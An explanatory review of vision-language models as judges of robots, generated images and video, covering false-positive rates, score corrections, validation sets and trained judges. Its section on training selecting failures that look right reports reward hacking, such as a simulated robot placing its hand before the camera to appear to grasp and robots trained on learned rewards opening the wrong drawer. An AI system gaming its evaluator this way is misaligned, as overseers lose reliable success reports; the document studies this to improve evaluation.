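A VLM judge's spatial mistakes become wrong verdicts about the system it is judging. Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a tray but stops with the cube still in its gripper, 1 cm above the tray floor. A judge that can't see the gap in the camera image will report success.

A judge that answers "success" or "failure" makes a false positive when it passes a real failure and a false negative when it rejects a real success. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge passes, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes. The damage from each kind of error depends on how the verdict is used.

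### Four roles for a judge

| Role | What the verdict decides | Most costly error |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer in an evaluation | Which system ranks higher | Error rates that differ between systems |
| Reward model in training | Which behaviour the system repeats | False positives |
| Success detector | Whether a robot retries or moves on | Usually false positives |
| Monitor | Whether an alarm goes off | False positives, which here are missed failures |

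A scorer can make many errors and still rank systems correctly, as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

For a reward model, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives because most early attempts fail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that passes every success and 10% of the failures gives 10 deserved rewards and 99 undeserved ones. A judge that rejects 10% of the successes and passes no failures gives nine rewards, all deserved. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by flipping rewards at random. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more harmful.

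*RoboReward* (2026) points out that missed successes still weaken the learning signal. In one of its examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. The model also made the opposite error, giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put the toy.

A success detector's verdict determines what a robot does next. A false positive might lead the robot to put the lid on an empty pot. After a false negative, the robot repeats a finished task, which wastes time and can undo the work, for example by knocking over a stack of blocks.

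A monitor with a high false-negative rate stays silent during many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of text-based transaction agents, gives the example of a monitor that catches a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm. If that monitor flags 10% of attempts, half of all attempts failed. The study warns that an alarm rate near zero reveals nothing about the true failure rate. False alarms are also a problem, because people may start to ignore the alarms.

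### How errors distort a success rate

Let s be a system's true success rate. Out of N attempts, sN succeed, and the judge passes a share TPR of them. The other (1 − s)N fail, and the judge passes a share FPR of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the measured success rate:

m = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

In this invented example, the judge passes 90% of the successes of two robots. Robot A's failures are easy to recognise because it drops the cube outside the tray. Robot B tends to stop with the cube just above the tray floor, which looks like a success on camera, so the judge passes more of its failures.

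| 400 attempts each | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 120 (30%) | 100 (25%) |
| Successes passed | 108 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Failures passed | 56 of 280 (20%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| Measured successes | 164 (41%) | 195 (49%) |

Robot B is worse but ranks first. It would rank first whenever the judge passed more than about 25% of its failures, so even a five-point difference in false-positive rates is enough to reverse this ranking.

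*RobotArena ∞* (2025) used a VLM to score robot policies, the programs that control robots. In one simulated environment, a policy called Octo scored much higher than the others, although all it did was slowly lower its arm onto the workbench.

### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

s = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR. In practice, people label a sample of attempts to estimate the two rates.

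With each robot's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

- Robot A: (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30
- Robot B: (0.4875 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.25

Labelling attempts is expensive, so an evaluator might estimate the error rates on robot A and use them for both. Robot B's corrected rate would then be (0.4875 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.41, and its false lead would grow from 8 points to 11. With shared error rates,

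corrected difference = measured difference / (TPR − FPR)

The divisor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that beats guessing, so a shared correction widens the measured gap and cannot reverse a wrong ranking.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. A judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing 12.7 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the 33-point gap.

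Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), so when the two are close, it magnifies every sampling error. If TPR is 0.60 and FPR is 0.50, an error of 2 points in the measured rate shifts the corrected rate by 20 points.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate that people found in the labelled sample:

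estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other attempts − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology case, it got the direction right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

Human labels alone may be the better choice when two systems have similar success rates. Separating robots A and B with the first correction requires a margin of error of at most 5 points, the difference between them. Even if everything except the false-positive rates were known exactly, that would take about 900 labelled failures from each robot, and so at least 1,200 labelled attempts per robot. Comparing the success rates directly from human labels would take about 610 attempts per robot for the same margin.

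### Training selects failures that look right

A system trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge approves. In an early example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the judges were people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. Software fitted a reward function to their choices, and the system learned to maximise that reward.

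A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a flat picture, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A VLM shown the same pictures would also have needed better evidence.

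The robot didn't need to intend to deceive. Another invented example shows how the selection works. At first, 20% of a robot's attempts succeed, 8% fail in a way the camera can't show, and 72% fail obviously. The judge passes 90% of the successes, 80% of the hidden failures and 5% of the obvious ones. In each round, the robot learns to reproduce the mix of attempts the judge passed.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
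|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (%) | 20 | 64 | 75 |
| Hidden failures (%) | 8 | 23 | 24 |
| Obvious failures (%) | 72 | 13 | 1 |
| Judge's false-positive rate (%) | 12.5 | 53 | 77 |
| Measured success rate (%) | 28 | 77 | 87 |

The robot has improved a lot, but hidden failures are three times as common as before. The judge's false-positive rate has also risen sixfold, although the judge hasn't changed. An evaluator who corrected the final score using the original error rates would report a success rate of 96% instead of 75%.

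Random errors don't have this effect, because a judge that passed every failure with the same probability would give the robot no reason to prefer one kind of failure over another. Experiments that flip rewards at random therefore probably understate the harm of spatial errors, which are systematic.

### Cases with VLM rewards

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut in place, using only a VLM's verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In pick-and-place tasks like this one, the VLM often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the object.

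Their remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions automatically, using a few demonstrations in which people have marked when the task is complete. The software looks for the instructions with the highest value of

(1 − FPR) + 0.01 × TPR

This puts almost all the weight on avoiding false positives. But instructions that make the judge reject everything then score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search several times and keep the best result. The new instructions led to better policies in their simulated tasks and also worked on a real robot.

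Training a robot with a judge that makes spatial errors can raise its success rate while also making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot mistakenly opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the correct reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

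They explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its original behaviour:

new share of an outcome = old share × average of e^(r/β) for that outcome / average of e^(r/β) for all attempts

Here r is the reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above the overall average, so both became more common, while attempts that had achieved little became rarer.

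The usual accuracy check did not reveal this. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most failures were obvious, so the overall figure mostly reflected them.

The explanation also held in a second task, in which the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one particular position. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often if that cube started there. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

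The drawer problem carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10% after training with the correct reward. In simulation, Luo and colleagues removed the problem by returning every object that the instructions didn't mention to its original place and re-rendering the images before Robometer scored them. A policy trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials on the real robot.

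Some VLM rewards cause no visible problems. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), the true reward rose along with the VLM's and never fell while the VLM's kept rising. This is only limited reassurance, because true success also rose in the drawer task.

### A better robot can be harder to judge

The failures that remain after training can become harder to detect even when the judge has no part in the training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a cube in a tray with a 2 cm rim. In each round, they refitted the robot's controller to the attempts the simulator confirmed as successes. A VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the results from a low camera at the front but didn't influence the training.

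| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (%) | 66.8 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that end with the cube held above the tray floor (%) | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of those that the judge passes (%) | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| Attempts that end this way and pass (%) | 5.0 | 0.9 |

Training removed most of the failures, but a larger share of the remaining ones happen below the rim, which can hide the gap under the cube. The monitor now misses half of the failures of this kind, up from a third. People who rely on the robot are still better off, because undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

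Selecting successes explains only part of the increase. Refitting the controller to all of its attempts, good and bad, still raised the judge's pass rate for these failures to 41.4%. More than half of the increase may therefore come from how this controller is fitted, and might not appear with other robots.

### Errors that the judge and the system share

A judge is least likely to notice a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose a system answers true-or-false questions about depth, and the judge marks the answers by comparing them with its own. Both are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions, so the system's measured accuracy is 68%. If both follow the same 2-D cue and fail on the same questions, the measured accuracy is 100%, which is higher than the 80% that a system with no errors would get from this judge.

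Studies show that text models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models received scores that were too high, especially if they came from the same company as that model.

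*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. Neither study tested spatial questions. Judges plausibly favor similar models on those questions too, because the three commercial models in CueClash all had large shortcut gaps for the same relations.

Judges also share errors, which limits what a panel of them can achieve. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) took a majority vote of the three best judges in its test of robot videos. The vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.83.

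Non-visual evidence may help a judge more than using another model would. For example, a force sensor in the gripper can register contact that no camera shows. Four of the 14 datasets in *FailBench* include force measurements or sound, but its judges received only pictures and the robot's instructions.

### What a validation set must contain

A validation set is a collection of attempts with known outcomes, used to measure a judge's error rates. It can be badly misleading if it lacks the failures that matter. In the first validation set that Guan and colleagues used, their judge passed none of the tray failures from the low front camera, but all the cubes held in the air were above the rim. They then built 40 new scenes with the cube both above and below the rim. The judge passed none of the 160 failures above the rim but 148 of the 160 below it.

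The set therefore needs near misses, such as a cube 1 cm above its target or a peg that stops just short of its hole. These become rare as a system improves. If 1.8% of attempts fail in a particular way, collecting 100 examples takes more than 5,000 attempts, so some near misses have to be staged. Navasardyan and colleagues caution that staged failures can leave visible traces that a judge learns to recognise. A good set mixes staged failures with natural ones, including recent failures from the system under test.

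Misleading 2-D cues should appear among the successes as well as the failures, because otherwise a judge can do well by rejecting anything doubtful. A failure might show a gripper that overlaps an object in the image without touching it, and a success might show an object that appears to be outside its box because of the camera angle. The difference in false-positive rate between failures that look right and failures that look wrong shows how much the judge relies on appearance.

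The set should also include views from several cameras, because a failure hidden from one may be obvious from another. But extra views don't help if the judge doesn't compare them. In one *FailBench* example, a gripper never closed around a bunch of grapes. The gripper seemed to be holding them in the first camera's view, but two other views clearly showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered "success".

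Adding cameras has had mixed results. In *I-FailSense* (2025), a second view raised GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting failures from 57.6% to 63.1%. In *RoboWorld* (2026), adding a view from the robot's wrist made GPT-4o a worse judge, but the videos were AI-generated and the wrist view had more visual flaws. Testers should run the judge with each camera alone and with all of them together. They can also test a judge on a camera it wasn't trained on. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) did this by training judges on a front camera and testing them on a back one.

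Each kind of failure needs enough examples to estimate its own false-positive rate. If a judge passes none of 30 near misses, its true false-positive rate on near misses could still be as high as about 10%. A stricter threshold can lower the rate. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) produced far fewer false positives when it counted an attempt as a success only if it gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. No threshold helps when a failure and a success produce the same picture, because any rule that rejects one will also reject the other.

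## Vision-language models as judges of robots, images and video

The best current VLM judges assess more than 90% of recordings correctly in some sets of robot recordings. They make more mistakes when the robot is unfamiliar or the outcome depends on exactly where an object ended up. A judge can also reach a wrong verdict by misreading the instruction, missing a brief event or assuming that the robot succeeded, so few studies show that a spatial error was the cause.

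### How a judge scores a recorded attempt

The judge receives the instruction given to the robot, such as "Pull the drawer out", and a video of the attempt or a few frames from it. Some judges output only "success" or "failure". In *RoboReward*, a benchmark from January 2026, the judge scores the final state of the scene from 1 to 5.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
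| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − right score|

If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The average also doesn't show how large the individual mistakes are. A judge with an error of 0.665 might be one point off on about two-thirds of the attempts, or it might give full marks to a complete failure in about one attempt out of six and score the rest perfectly. The second pattern would do far more harm if a robot learned from the judge's scores.

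The benchmark contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures from them by either changing the instruction so that it no longer matched what the robot did, or cutting the video off early. A person then checked every example. These failures test whether a judge compares the video with the instruction, but many don't require it to judge small gaps or depth.

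### Scores on robot recordings

In October 2026, *FLORA* (2026) added results for GPT-6 Astra and for a new trained judge, Flora-Rewarder. The second column of the table covers RoboArena, a part of the benchmark in which the people who ran the robots also scored the attempts.

| Average error (lower is better) | All attempts | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | – |
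| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 45,000 scored attempts. It had the lowest error of the 22 models in the January study, but Astra has since overtaken it without special training for the task. *FLORA* used different numbers of frames for different models, so small differences between their results mean little.

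GPT-5 mini's second place in January may partly reflect its role in building the test. The researchers used it to analyse the videos, plan the altered instructions and check the resulting scores, and the people who verified the examples saw its reasoning, so the right answers may lean towards its judgements. On RoboArena, where people supplied the original scores, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

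A model's overall error also poorly predicts its error on a particular robot. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested the models of autumn 2026 on success-or-failure verdicts. RoboJev-27B, the judge Chen trained, received ten frames and, where available, the last frame from other cameras. The GPT and Claude models received only four frames from one camera. The first two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

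| Accuracy (%) | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (459) | Clear public videos (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 | 93.3 |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1 | 79.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 | 94.1 |

"Familiar" means RoboJev's training included the same robot model and most of the same tasks. On the 80 attempts at the two tasks it had not trained on, Astra and Sol each judged about 96% correctly and RoboJev 92.5%, a difference of only three attempts.

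All the judges did much worse on the second set. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 78% misjudges more than a fifth of attempts if successes and failures are equally common. The high scores on public videos don't cover unclear cases. The person who labelled 200 of these videos couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, and Chen left those out. Anyone using the judge on such videos would still have to deal with the unclear ones.

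Chen's scores measure how often the verdicts are wrong but not why. When RoboJev was given only the last frame from each camera, its chance of rating a random success above a random failure on the unfamiliar robots fell from 89% to 78%. This suggests that some verdicts depend on what happened earlier in the attempt.

### Missed gaps and expected successes

The errors that look most clearly spatial come from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. As described earlier, it gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel. It also gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in another *RoboReward* video, in which the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut.

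The researchers attribute the monkey error to a lack of simple spatial reasoning, but their follow-up suggests that the model may have filled in what robots usually do in such videos instead of misjudging a distance. When they asked the model to describe the drawer video, it reported that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. It also described the gripper lowering the monkey onto the towel.

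It is also unclear how much the monkey video shows, because the researchers call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame "ambiguous" in another. If the frame is ambiguous, a second camera would have helped the judge more than better spatial reasoning.

Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar bias towards answering "success" in their robot-video test, FailBench. They informally checked the reasoning of an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on a small share of its errors. The reasoning often mentioned an unclear detail, but the model still answered "success". The uncertainty came either from the camera angle or from an instruction that didn't define success precisely. In these cases, the image left a spatial fact unclear, but the mistake was in how the model resolved the uncertainty.

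Not every judge leans this way. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev tended to rate success as less likely than it was.

Some wrong verdicts come from the wording of the instruction rather than from errors in spatial reasoning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes an experiment by Jeung and colleagues that kept the video the same and reworded the instruction. When the vocabulary changed, GPT-5.1 rated 15% of 613 attempts as a failure under one wording and a success under another. When the instruction switched between describing the action and describing the goal, this happened in 30% of 834 attempts. Judges trained to provide robot rewards were much more stable. Researchers who use only one wording could therefore mistake sensitivity to language for a problem with vision.

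### Which failures a trained judge misses

The best evidence for a spatial cause comes from sorting a judge's errors by type of failure. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this for its own judge, which is built on InternVL3-8B and trained on about 31,000 examples. The judge, also called Guardian, compares pictures taken before and after each step of a task and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It also checks the robot's plan before the robot starts.

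| What went wrong in the step | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|
| The robot made no progress | 96 |
| The gripper missed the object | 89 |
| The gripper didn't close | 86 |
| The robot used the wrong object | 85 |
| The right object ended in the wrong state or place | 61 |

Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and caught 76% of failed ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of failed steps it judged successful, was 24%. (Pacaud and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 9% because they count a reported failure as a positive.) It missed 39% of failures that left an object in the wrong state or place. In these cases the robot handled the right object and completed a movement, and only the result shows the error.

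Pacaud and colleagues also show three spatial mistakes by Guardian. It missed that an object was upside down, misjudged the relative heights of several items, and accepted that a pot was below a burner when the pot was above it. The last example is weaker evidence of a spatial error, because some failures in that dataset were created by swapping a preposition in the instruction and leaving the pictures unchanged. The model may have located the pot correctly but missed the changed preposition.

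An annotator then read Guardian's reasoning on 300 examples and looked for the first mistake behind each wrong verdict. Depending on the dataset, 68–93% of the errors began with an inaccurate description of the pictures, and the rest with a faulty conclusion from an accurate description. Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, often expressed a doubt and then ignored it. The percentages are rough, because Guardian's accuracy implies only about 15 to 20 errors per 100 examples. An inaccurate description can also name the wrong object, which isn't a spatial error. Still, *Guardian* provides better evidence of a spatial cause than an overall accuracy score does.

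### Differences of a few millimetres

Judging is harder when the two attempts being compared look almost the same. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (June 2026) showed models two frames and asked which was closer to completing the task. They give the example of a gripper that misses its grasp because it is 1 mm out of line.

Gemini 3 scored 54.7% on eight simulated kitchen tasks and 55.4% on eight real ones, where guessing would score 50%. After training on the same robots' successes and failures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.6% on the simulated tasks and 90.0% on the real ones.

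These results show wrong verdicts but don't establish that errors in 3-D reasoning caused them. A 1 mm misalignment is hard to see even when it runs across the picture, where detecting it takes no sense of depth. Sudhakar and colleagues also tested two other methods that estimate a robot's progress. The methods' average accuracy fell from 73% for frames more than seven seconds apart to 56% for frames one to five seconds apart, so the size of the visible change matters.

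The way the researchers made the pairs may also have lowered Gemini's score. In some pairs, both frames come from one successful attempt, and the later frame counts as better even if the arm has barely moved. Other pairs match a success with a failure at the same moment, sometimes so early that the two attempts still look alike. A person might do little better than chance on such pairs. The trained model could do better by learning how this robot tends to succeed and fail. When Sudhakar and colleagues trained it only on successes, its accuracy at telling successes from failures dropped by 26%.

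### Judges of generated images

A judge of generated images receives the prompt and the picture, and often answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. On general questions, such judges agree fairly well with people. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests pictures generated from several reference images, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each matched the majority of five annotators on 85% of 5,924 checklist items. This figure is only a baseline, because overall agreement could be high even if few of the items were about space.

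Judges can also agree with people about where things are in a two-dimensional image. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) studies whether the order in which a prompt names things affects where an image generator puts them. It compares four small open judges with experts on 2,400 labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.81 and the weakest judge scored 0.47.

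The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got only 43% of Zou and Marttinen's depth questions right when the nearer object was higher in the picture. The two tests differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a judge that is reliable on layout in the picture may not be reliable on depth.

Other flaws are easier for people to catch than for VLMs. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found correlations of 0.57–0.70 between a VLM's ratings and people's, which was often as close as people came to one another. Agreement was weaker on visible defects, where the VLM was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. Because these defects share one score, the study doesn't show how much of the leniency concerned layout.

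Only one test isolates a spatial error, and its judge was an old model, GPT-4o. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) describes pairs of pictures of one scene in which the researchers changed an object's pose but kept everything else plausible. The two pictures could not both be correct if nothing in the scene had moved. When GPT-4o scored these pairs, its preference matched the human assessment 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

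In that experiment, GPT-4o judged whether the picture matched its caption, which is the usual task in image benchmarks. An impossible pair can still match the caption "a chair beside a table", so the question may explain part of the failure. The researchers also found that models struggled when asked directly to find the inconsistent object. The best score on rotated objects in the test by Cao and colleagues was 9.5%, so newer models share at least some of this difficulty.

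*MindView* (2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. In this benchmark, image generators produce new views of a scene from ten reference pictures. Three experts and a VLM judge each ranked the output of four generators on 210 samples. In 92.4% of the samples, all three experts gave the same ranking and the judge matched it. There are 24 ways to rank four generators, so chance is very unlikely to explain this agreement.

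Two features of the test made the ranking easier. The judge also received the real picture from the new viewpoint, so it could compare two pictures without working out what the scene should look like. The generators also probably differed a lot in quality, since three experts would rarely agree on a full ranking otherwise. The ranking combined spatial accuracy with meaning and picture quality. Separate spatial scores were less reliable, since the judge rated every generator lower on spatial accuracy than the experts did. *MindView* therefore shows that a judge can rank clearly different generators when it has the real picture for comparison, which a judge of ordinary generated images does not have.

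There is less evidence on generated rooms. In *ScenePilot* (2026), people and a VLM judge largely agreed about which of three programs produced the most correct furniture layouts. But a random order of the three would match the human order one time in six, and the researchers call the analysis auxiliary.

### Judges of generated video

Video adds a spatial demand, because objects must keep their shape and place while they or the camera move. *TRAVL* (2025) includes a test built from 150 real videos of everyday scenes. For each one, the researchers had a video generator continue from the first frame in a physically unrealistic way. They wrote multiple-choice questions that were hard to answer from the text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 41% on the unrealistic videos.

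That model is now more than a year old, and the score doesn't show why the model made mistakes. A judge that accepts an impossible video might have missed a brief event, misjudged where an object was, or seen everything correctly without recognising that the events were impossible.

The answer format can also affect the result. *PhysVista* (2026) has models rate a single video from 1 to 5 and pick the more realistic of two videos. A judge that rates every video too high will do badly at the first task but may still do well at the second. The second ability matters more for choosing the better of two video generators.

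People can't always tell either, so *PhyMetric* (2026) had 50 annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions from the videos alone and used their accuracy as a ceiling.

### Training the judge

Developers can reply that these problems are largely fixable, because a general model's training data includes few robot failures and further training can teach it to recognise them. The strongest support comes from robots that learned from a judge's scores. In *RoboReward*, a real robot arm practised two tasks under three sources of reward. Each figure is the share of 20 trials that succeeded afterwards.

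| Source of reward | Toy placed on towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

The trained judge was far more useful than the general robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less useful than a person. Gemini hardly helped with the toy task, in which it had earlier judged a hovering toy to be in place. Poor spatial reasoning could explain this result, but the researchers don't report how often the model made this mistake during training.

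A trained judge can also check a robot while it works. Pacaud and colleagues had a robot arm put food in a box, arrange fruit and stack cups. When the judge reported a failure, the robot could try again up to three times. In half the trials, people disturbed the robot by moving or swapping objects.

| Successes | Undisturbed (of 60) | Disturbed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 28 | 25 |
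| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Part of the improvement comes from retrying, which the robot without a judge couldn't do. Both judges allowed retries, so comparing them avoids this problem. The untrained judge helped when people interfered. It didn't help otherwise, perhaps because it sent the robot back to steps it had already completed. Guardian helped whether or not people interfered.

Gains on familiar robots may not extend to new ones. Training raised RoboJev's balanced accuracy by seven points on the familiar robot, but on unfamiliar ones the trained model did no better than the original. The developers of *Robometer* (2026), the reward model in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, report that it clearly separates good attempts from bad ones, but in Chen's outside comparison its balanced accuracy was only 68% on the familiar robot and 60% on the others. On the unfamiliar robots, it still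 rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, so a better cutoff between success and failure would probably have improved its verdicts.

Accuracy also depends on which recorded failures a model trains on. Guardian's base model improved on all three outside datasets when it trained on both simulated and real recordings. When it trained on simulated recordings alone, its accuracy on one of those datasets fell from 75% to 66%.

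Training on artificial failures may not prepare a judge for natural ones. When *RoboReward* left the altered instructions and shortened videos out of the training data, its smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but stayed at about 0.80 on RoboArena, whose failures are natural. The paper concludes that the artificial failures help the judge to generalise. But most failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same procedure as the artificial training failures, so the model may mainly have learned to recognise failures of that kind.

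Even a well-trained judge can lower a robot's success rate on some tasks. Sudhakar and colleagues used theirs to choose among five possible movements at each step. The robot's success rate rose by about 11 percentage points on average in three real tasks, and from 43.6% to 49.5% across 18 simulated ones. Most of the simulated gains came from doors, buttons and levers. Success fell in four of the five pick-and-place tasks, by 13 points in two of them. The simulator showed the judge exactly where each movement would lead, so poor predictions can't explain the losses, and the judge must have chosen some movements that led to worse results later.

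### More cameras and other sensors

When Pacaud and colleagues gave their judge several views as separate images, its accuracy on completed steps rose from 72% to 83%. Combining the views into one image raised it only to 74%, probably because each view then had less detail. Some earlier robot judges used combined images, so part of their weakness may have been easy to avoid.

The benefit of extra images may depend on training. Chen tested RoboJev's base model on the familiar robot with four frames from one camera, and again with ten frames plus the final frames from two other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 87.7% with the smaller set and 88.1% with the larger one. After robot training, the model scored 95.2% with the larger set. The base model apparently couldn't make much use of the extra images, although the prompt wording also differed between its two runs.

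Other sensors could settle some questions without any visual judgement. A position sensor on the drawer would have shown that it was still shut, and a gripper that still registers a load has not put the toy down. But a sensor detects only what it was built to detect, and neither of these would reveal that a cup is upside down.

The evidence for sensor checks is mostly indirect. In the drawer experiment, the simulator's correct reward stood in for a perfect sensor and largely prevented the rise in wrong-drawer failures that the learned judge had caused. Real sensors are noisier and cover less, so this result is an upper bound on what such checks could achieve.

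Generated videos have no physical scene in which to place a sensor. *PVBench* (2026) instead measures the objects in the video, covering 46 aspects that include geometric consistency and motion. The result depends less on a VLM's judgment, but the measurements still come from flat images and can be wrong where depth is unclear.
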